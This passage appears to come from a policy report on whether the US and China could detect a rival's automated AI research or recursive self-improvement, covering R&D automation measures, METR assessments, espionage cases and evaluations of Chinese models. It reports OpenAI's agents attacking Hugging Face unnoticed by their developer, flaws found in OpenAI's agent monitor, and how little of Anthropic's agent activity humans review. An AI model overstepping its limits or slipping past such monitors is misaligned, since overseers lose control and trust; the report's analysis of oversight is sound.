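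In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave an example of the red line: "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He thought that rivals could discern such a fleet and disrupt it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were already doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but people still directed or supervised them. An observer could therefore learn little from the number of agents. Fully automated research would differ only in lacking human direction, which neither a satellite nor a power meter can measure.

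In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of how far they had automated their own AI research. These show how well the companies' own staff can judge that progress, which limits what anyone else could find out.

### How the companies measure automation

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, a system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

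Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

The company based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and says it used its own models to rate them. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the ratings overstate Claude's role, the true share could be well below 26 per cent. If the bias was the same in both months, it would distort the increase less than the share itself.

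A second measure is how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

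METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, then examined the question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The assessment found that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was quite uncertain about that figure.

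These results conflict less than they seem to. If AI caused 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In early September, it announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

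| Measure | What it counts | Who rated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Share of research work that AI leads | Anthropic, using its own models | 26 per cent in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Speed of research compared with having no AI help | Anthropic | Just below 2 in the private version |
| METR's assessment | Growth in benchmark scores compared with an earlier period | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times |
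| OpenAI's research intern | Ability to do tasks of a few days under direction | OpenAI | Reached by September 2026 |

None of the four measures a recursion directly. The nearest equivalent is the share of work at AL5, which Anthropic puts at zero.

### Why the measures can diverge

A company can automate much of its research without speeding up the whole by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review of that code became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

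overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Suppose that this is right for the tasks they hand to AI, and that those tasks make up 55 per cent of all the work:

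1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) = 2.0

A twelvefold gain on more than half the work would then only double the overall speed. If AI instead did 26 per cent of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. These shares are illustrative, but they show how a foreign intelligence service could be misled if it stole only one of the numbers. An analyst who obtained only the staff poll might think that Anthropic was close to a recursion. METR considered the poll very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a productivity gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

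Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark figure also varied with the method of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on them may overstate progress in research, where choosing the right question is part of the job.

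### What an outsider could have known

Before Anthropic published its index, outsiders could have known from the company's own statements that Claude did a lot of its programming. They could also see how popular Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was elsewhere. The Next Web attributes 4.5 per cent of all public code contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, to it. But nobody could have worked out from this that Claude led 26 per cent of the research, because that figure came from private messages and work records.

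The acceleration was easier to observe, because anyone can test a released model, but the public evidence was ambiguous. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, found a jump in capability and guessed that a larger or better first stage of training was mostly responsible, but could not find reliable compute figures to check this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, looked partly at Anthropic's revenue, which grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. Such growth shows that customers want the models, but it is poor evidence of how Anthropic makes them.

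The clearest evidence was in models that Anthropic had not released. It finished training three of them between July and October, and METR published their codenames and dates in a November report. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes the findings as grounds for alarm but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who according to the post had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

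A state that relied on satellites would have done worse. According to METR, the acceleration came mainly from the use of AI in research rather than from faster growth in training compute, so satellite images of the buildings would have shown no particular sign of it.

OpenAI's research intern was equally hard for outsiders to verify. But the company has said publicly that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests it has not decided to hide its progress. A rival's intelligence service can plan around that date without stealing anything.

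*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress. He also defends the company's decision to remove most of METR's best evidence from the public version, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. A state trying to judge how close Anthropic is to a recursion would want those details.

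### What the insiders did not know

A foreign service might get the missing evidence by recruiting an employee or breaking into a network, but it would then have the same difficulty interpreting it that METR had with Anthropic's permission to see it. METR's researchers had internal benchmark scores, training data, about 15 interviews and frequent meetings with two of the company's best-informed specialists, but they still thought the true acceleration might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

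Anthropic has also set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research, well short of a recursion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nearly four months after that date, people who had seen the private data could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

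An earlier report also had problems. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on an employee survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. A spy's informant would presumably give much the same sort of answer as these employees did.

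Developers can also be slow to learn what their systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A spy who read every message at OpenAI on 17 July would probably have found nobody who knew of the agents' role. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its agents.

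At Anthropic, a monitor checks each agent action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. People see about 50 of the most serious, so no human reads most of the agents' work. If a company ordered a recursion, there would be plans and budgets for a spy to copy, but there might be no such documents if agents gradually took over decisions that people used to make.

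### A line crossed by degrees

In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis objects that a developer can approach a recursion in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, which he calls salami slicing. Delaney adds that a country could also increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs gradually, so that its rival never sees a sudden change.

Anthropic's index illustrates how hard it is to choose a red line. The share of research that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. A rival that had set its red line at 25 per cent would have had cause to attack in August, while one that had set it at 50 per cent would not yet have cause. Both thresholds are arbitrary. Full autonomy looks like a more natural boundary, but a company could stay formally below it by having one person approve each project, even if that person approved everything.

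Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some cases would be clear. They say disruption would be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines, since a state can leave its threshold vague or clarify it through talks and early, limited sabotage. Their example is persuasive about what should count as a violation, but it does not help an observer who sees 30,000 agents and has to find out how much their supervisors still decide.

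Abecassis's next objection is that AI capabilities advance together. A developer that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. A red line based on what models can do would therefore have to restrict ordinary commercial products. Hendrycks and Khoja avoid this by drawing the line at an activity, so a company may sell programming agents as long as it does not have them design their successors unsupervised.

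That makes the line fairer and harder to monitor. Other states can buy access to a released model and test its abilities, but they cannot see how its developer uses it internally. The developer might also switch quickly from permitted to forbidden use, because it already has the model and the chips. Abecassis describes this switch as an extremely short breakout.

### Weeks, months or years

How much this matters depends on how long a recursion would take. Abecassis writes that it could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, although his essay gives no figure. They estimate months to years instead, which they say matches most projections and leaves plenty of time for sabotage. Delaney also thinks that months to years would probably be long enough for China to notice and respond, unless a sudden breakthrough surprised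 it.

Events in 2026 suggest how long detection might take. OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and METR's assessment took 12 weeks from start to publication. Suppose a state then needs four weeks to decide and prepare, and one week to carry out the sabotage. These two figures are invented, and generous to the state. Detection and response together would then take six weeks in the faster case and 17 in the slower one.

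| Length of the recursion | Time left after quick detection | Time left after slow detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | none | none |
| 3 months | 7 weeks | none |
| 6 months | 20 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 2 years | 98 weeks | 87 weeks |

If Abecassis is right about the speed, even a service with an excellent source inside the company would be too late, whereas almost any competent service would have time if the recursion took two years. The dispute over MAIM is therefore sharpest for a recursion of several months, because the outcome then depends on the quality of the intelligence. A state also needs enough time for any further attempts. If each step up the escalation ladder takes six weeks to try and assess, a state with nine weeks left can try only one more.

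Waiting for proof would be costlier if the recursion sped up as it went. Suppose that the first AI-designed successor takes three months, and each later generation takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. However many generations follow, the total cannot exceed:

3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 10 months

If each generation takes half as long as the last, the limit is six months. A state that waited until the first successor appeared would have at most seven months left in the first case and three in the second.

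Nobody knows what the real ratio would be. Slow human review or a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the generations from getting shorter. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress take only months once AI agents automate the research, but no one has observed this process.

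Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, greater transparency could let states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis finds this argument circular because states are supposed to gain transparency by threatening sabotage, but the threat works only if they can already see when a rival crosses the line. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would fall between the two proposals. Rivals could base such a limit on Anthropic's index only if the company kept publishing it and they believed the numbers.

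## What Beijing can see of American AI companies

An analyst in Beijing can learn a great deal about American AI companies without stealing anything. The companies publish system cards, which describe a new model and how it performed in tests. Local governments publish permits. Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about their business, which is how the number of processors at Colossus 2 became public. Other sources reveal more about a laboratory's daily work, but they are harder to obtain, and a company that discovers one can cut it off.

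| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and company reports | Test results, some internal uses of AI | The company decides what to include |
| Permits and satellite pictures | Location, size and power supply of data centers | Little about what the chips are doing |
| Earnings reports | Spending, revenue, large orders | Totals for a whole company, published months late |
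| Press leaks | Delays, disputes, unreleased models | Patchy and hard to check |
| Hired staff | How a company works and what it has tried | Their knowledge goes out of date |
| Queries to public models | Abilities of released models | Nothing about unreleased ones |
| Cyber intrusion | Messages, plans, code, possibly weights | Discovery ends the access |
| Recruited insiders | The same, with explanations | Few employees know the whole project |

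Successful spies leave no public record, so the documented cases come from the bottom half of this list and mostly involve people who were caught or accused.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centers where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern any model's weights.

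During the same period, Ding was looking for work in China. The Wire China, a magazine that covered his trial, reports that a recruiter introduced him to several companies, and that one of them, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer in June 2022. In August, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell colleagues about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Even without obtaining any files, Chinese companies can learn a lot from engineers who have worked in America.

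Google's monitoring missed most of this. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator closed the case after Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge at the office in California. Google discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, more than 19 months after the first one. It found them after somebody outside the company reported that Ding had presented his own AI startup to investors in Beijing.

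Google had the records all along, but its software logged about six million uploads and downloads a day. If a filter wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of them, investigators would have 600 false alarms to check every day.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said that he had stolen the technology for China's benefit, and cited his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. But he applied in late 2023, months after the thefts the jury considered. In August the judge overturned all seven espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China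 were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets.

Ding's theft convictions stand, though he is appealing. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The following month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions do not reverse the judge's finding, because governments can impose them on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs.

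Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, so the case doesn't show that Chinese intelligence learned anything from them. But an employee of one of the world's richest technology companies was able to copy its secrets for a year without being stopped. Ding drew attention to himself by advertising his Google experience on stage. An insider working for an intelligence service would avoid doing that and might go undetected for longer.

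### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two unnamed people gave this account to The New York Times, whose story The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that nobody thought the hacker had ties to a foreign government.

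In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board that a hacker had accessed internal details about its AI, but it did not tell law enforcement, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, only because somebody talked to a reporter. Other companies may have had breaches that they didn't disclose or never noticed.

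The OpenAI hacker apparently lacked a state's resources but still reached a forum where researchers discussed their work, which a state watching a rival would want to read. Such discussions might reveal that AI agents had begun to choose research projects without human direction. They would be much less useful for covert sabotage, which requires access to systems that the hacker did not reach.

### Millions of questions to Claude

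Chinese companies can also study American models by using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it alleges that the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

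Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other firms had seen some of the same activity. Its post describes these records without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusation, because it supports restrictions on chip sales to China and cites distillation as a reason to keep them. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded when it published its story.

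The American government then made similar accusations. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the claims "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude to build its Kimi K3 model. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the US of "AI hegemonism" and threatening to retaliate, as The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* reports.

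China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also said that distillation was widespread in both countries, as CSET points out in its introduction to the translated statement *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After American intelligence agencies issued a joint advisory in September, the ministry described distillation as a normal technical and commercial issue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The denial is compatible with the claim that distillation is normal, but that claim would matter little if nobody in China had done it. No court has tested the allegations.

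If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers follow its products very closely. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A Chinese intelligence service could presumably measure a new public model just as quickly. It would learn nothing this way about Anthropic's unreleased models, where METR found the clearest evidence that research was speeding up.

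### How strong the defences are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for AI companies, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
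| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

Companies keep the details of their defences private, so outsiders can place them only roughly on this scale. The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not cover state-sponsored programmes aimed specifically at the company. In August 2025, AI Frontiers called security at American laboratories "shockingly lax", even at the largest. Delaney thinks American security probably won't be good enough to stop China from tracking technical work inside US AI projects. Companies may have improved their security since then, but none of this suggests that they could keep out a Chinese intelligence service that made them its first priority.

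That weakness is useful for MAIM. Delaney says a government that favours MAIM should forgo level 5 security, partly so that rivals could use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A company at level 4 would still stop criminals, terrorists and most states, and only a major effort by one of the few most capable states would succeed. But such an effort might take a long time, and a deterrent against an intelligence recursion may have only months to work.

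The levels also rank attackers by skill and effort, not by what they want. A company cannot let in Chinese intelligence officers checking on its progress while keeping out equally skilled Russian officers trying to copy its weights. If AI tools make criminals better at hacking, a security level that once kept them out may no longer be enough, and raising it would also shut out more of the states trying to monitor the company.

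The hacker who breached OpenAI could read about the company's work but could not take its models. As a partial solution, a developer might create a similar gap deliberately by guarding its weights at security level 5 and its research plans less strictly. Rivals could then still see some of its work, but the stricter security would also obstruct a rival that wanted to sabotage the weights or the training run. That rival might know that recursive self-improvement had begun but have no covert way to stop it.

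Fully protecting everything would weaken deterrence. China could still see the data centers by satellite and bomb them, but it would have to guess what was happening inside. To Beijing, a company that sealed itself off to protect its trade secrets would look much like one hiding a recursion.

### Watching and stealing

AI Frontiers notes "a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress" and stealing the secrets needed to get ahead. A spy who reads how a company trains its best model learns both how advanced the company is and how to catch up with it. A company that finds an intruder in its network usually can't tell which the intruder wanted, and the intruder's government may want both.

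The amount taken sometimes suggests whether the taker wanted to evaluate a model or copy it. A few thousand test questions are enough to measure a model's abilities, so 13 million exchanges would be excessive for anyone who only wanted to know how good Claude was. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are closer to what a thorough evaluation might need, although Anthropic says DeepSeek used some of them to have Claude grade answers or write out reasoning in a form suited to training. Stolen weights are harder to interpret, because a state could take them just to test the model privately and would still end up with a copy.

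Delaney points out that successful theft could remove the reason for sabotage. If China could still steal American weights during a recursion, it might expect to stay close behind and see no need to attack. He adds that with fewer chips, China might be unable to compete even with the same models. Weak security could therefore help prevent a monopoly by spreading the dangerous system to a second state, which MAIM's proponents do not want.

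Victims have good reason to treat all spying as theft. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, Anthropic has responded to the alleged distillation with stricter identity checks and better detection, and the White House has promised to share intelligence with American developers. These measures protect commercial secrets, but they also make it harder for a Chinese analyst to tell whether an American project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying during the Cold War, yet failed missions still caused dangerous confrontations. No such understanding covers AI companies, and the American response to the Ding case suggests that Washington is not seeking one.

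### Knowing the work without knowing where it leads

Even perfect access to a company's code and messages would show only its present work. Delaney argues that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on its development. A Chinese intelligence service might know how many experiments Claude runs without human direction, yet be unable to tell its leaders whether the result will be a better programming assistant or a system that can neutralise China's nuclear weapons.

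Leaders also have to believe the second possibility is real. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, can become superintelligent. If the doubters are wrong, China might focus on other designs and be surprised by an American project it had followed in detail. American analysts made a similar mistake about the Soviet bomb.

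This scepticism is hard to measure from outside, and not everyone shares it. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Rongshu's chairman wrote to Ding that the path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) had opened. One entrepreneur's message does not show what the Communist Party's leaders think, and their views may have changed as AI has improved. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow greatly in the coming years, but thinks its establishment may still struggle to take seriously the idea that AI could give one state decisive power.

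Delaney's recommendations for an American government that wanted MAIM to work include making China more aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence and more worried about them. Washington would have to persuade Beijing that American companies might soon build something worth attacking them for.

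## What Washington can see of Chinese AI companies

American analysts have one advantage over their counterparts in Beijing because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, while OpenAI and Anthropic only let outsiders query their best models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a state media report from Guangming Online. Even AI Frontiers, which doubts that either country can observe the other well enough, considers this openness an advantage for Washington.

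### What the companies publish

A model's downloaded files show its size and design, and sometimes where it came from. Rakuten launched AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but people who looked at its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. An intelligence service could use the same check to tell a new Chinese design from a reworked old one.

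A government can also test an open model in private. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Testing is harder without the weights. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

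Chinese companies publish less about safety and internal use. Z.ai reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or its safeguards. Its Hong Kong stock-market listing in January 2026 revealed more about its finances, which unlisted companies don't have to publish. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that would rent about 6,000 chips for a year, though Z.ai can also spend money from investors.

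Procurement notices mostly come from public buyers. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and defence companies had published in 2020. Such records can show what the military wants, but not what a private developer is training. They have also become harder to consult because some Chinese data providers cut back foreign customers' access in 2023.

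### How far behind the released models are

Several organisations have measured the gap between Chinese and American models, and their answers range from four to eight months.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. But Chinese companies make practically all the up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

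CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

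DeepSeek's own test results would put V4 only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. A developer can't prepare a model for a test it hasn't seen. CAISI had also committed to its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, but adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may make the models perform worse.

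UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated attack. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

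| Evaluator | Date | Model or models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

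The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggests that the gap in hacking ability has stopped narrowing, which would not be surprising. UK AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the joint test in July, when the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

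### What a released model leaves out

These tests measure what a company had finished by the day of release. It may already have a better model in its own offices, as Anthropic did for much of 2026. The gap between the two countries' best internal models is therefore:

internal gap = gap at release + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose that the gap at release is six months and that American companies keep a new model to themselves for four months. The true gap is nine months if Chinese companies hold theirs for one month, and two months if they hold theirs for eight. These holding times are invented. An analyst who had only the released models could not tell the two cases apart.

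Released weights also do not show whether a recursion has begun, since a laboratory could run one using a model that foreign governments downloaded and tested months earlier.

### Models that stay in China

Some leading Chinese developers have begun to withhold weights. Alibaba's first major closed model was Qwen3-Max in September 2025, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). In spring 2026, Alibaba released more models that customers could use only through its own service, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to a need for revenue. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to release major models openly.

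So far, Chinese companies' closed models don't seem to be far ahead of their open ones. In Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. But the index can include a closed model only if outsiders can use it.

The Chinese government may restrict that access. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign use of the most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) takes this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided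 how to balance the two.

On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would cover the weights of models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. Open releases could therefore continue, but officials would have a way to stop one. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets as a way to collect data before deciding what to license.

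If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Washington would lose its most reliable measurements of Chinese AI capabilities. It would also have to work out whether the companies were withholding the models to win paying customers or to hide something.

### Laws, travel and lost spies

It is much harder to find out what Chinese companies don't publish. China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. A researcher therefore cannot be sure that discussing a training run with a foreigner is legal. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went had to report their plans first and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees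 had to hand in their passports. These rules give American intelligence officers fewer chances to meet possible sources outside China.

The CIA has also lost many of its sources in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Investigators disagreed over whether a traitor had exposed them or China had broken into the system the CIA used to contact them. In 2023 the agency's director said it had made progress in rebuilding its network, though the earlier killings and imprisonments may deter potential recruits. It is not publicly known whether the new network includes anyone at an AI company.

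According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, partly because the Chinese state faces few limits on watching its own people. Leading companies also have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, which makes commercial projects harder to distinguish from state ones. But these ties may also give Washington more places to look, because a company that reports to several ministries leaves copies of its plans in all of them.

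Hacking can gather information without an in-person meeting. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and read internal email. This shows that the agency was able to get into a large Chinese technology company's systems, but the breach happened more than a decade ago, and Huawei has had good reason to improve its security since.

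### How American agencies are organised

In October 2021 the CIA announced a China Mission Center and a separate centre for new technologies and other global issues. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the intelligence agencies to work with the Department of Energy, CAISI and the White House to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, this includes assessing the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition.

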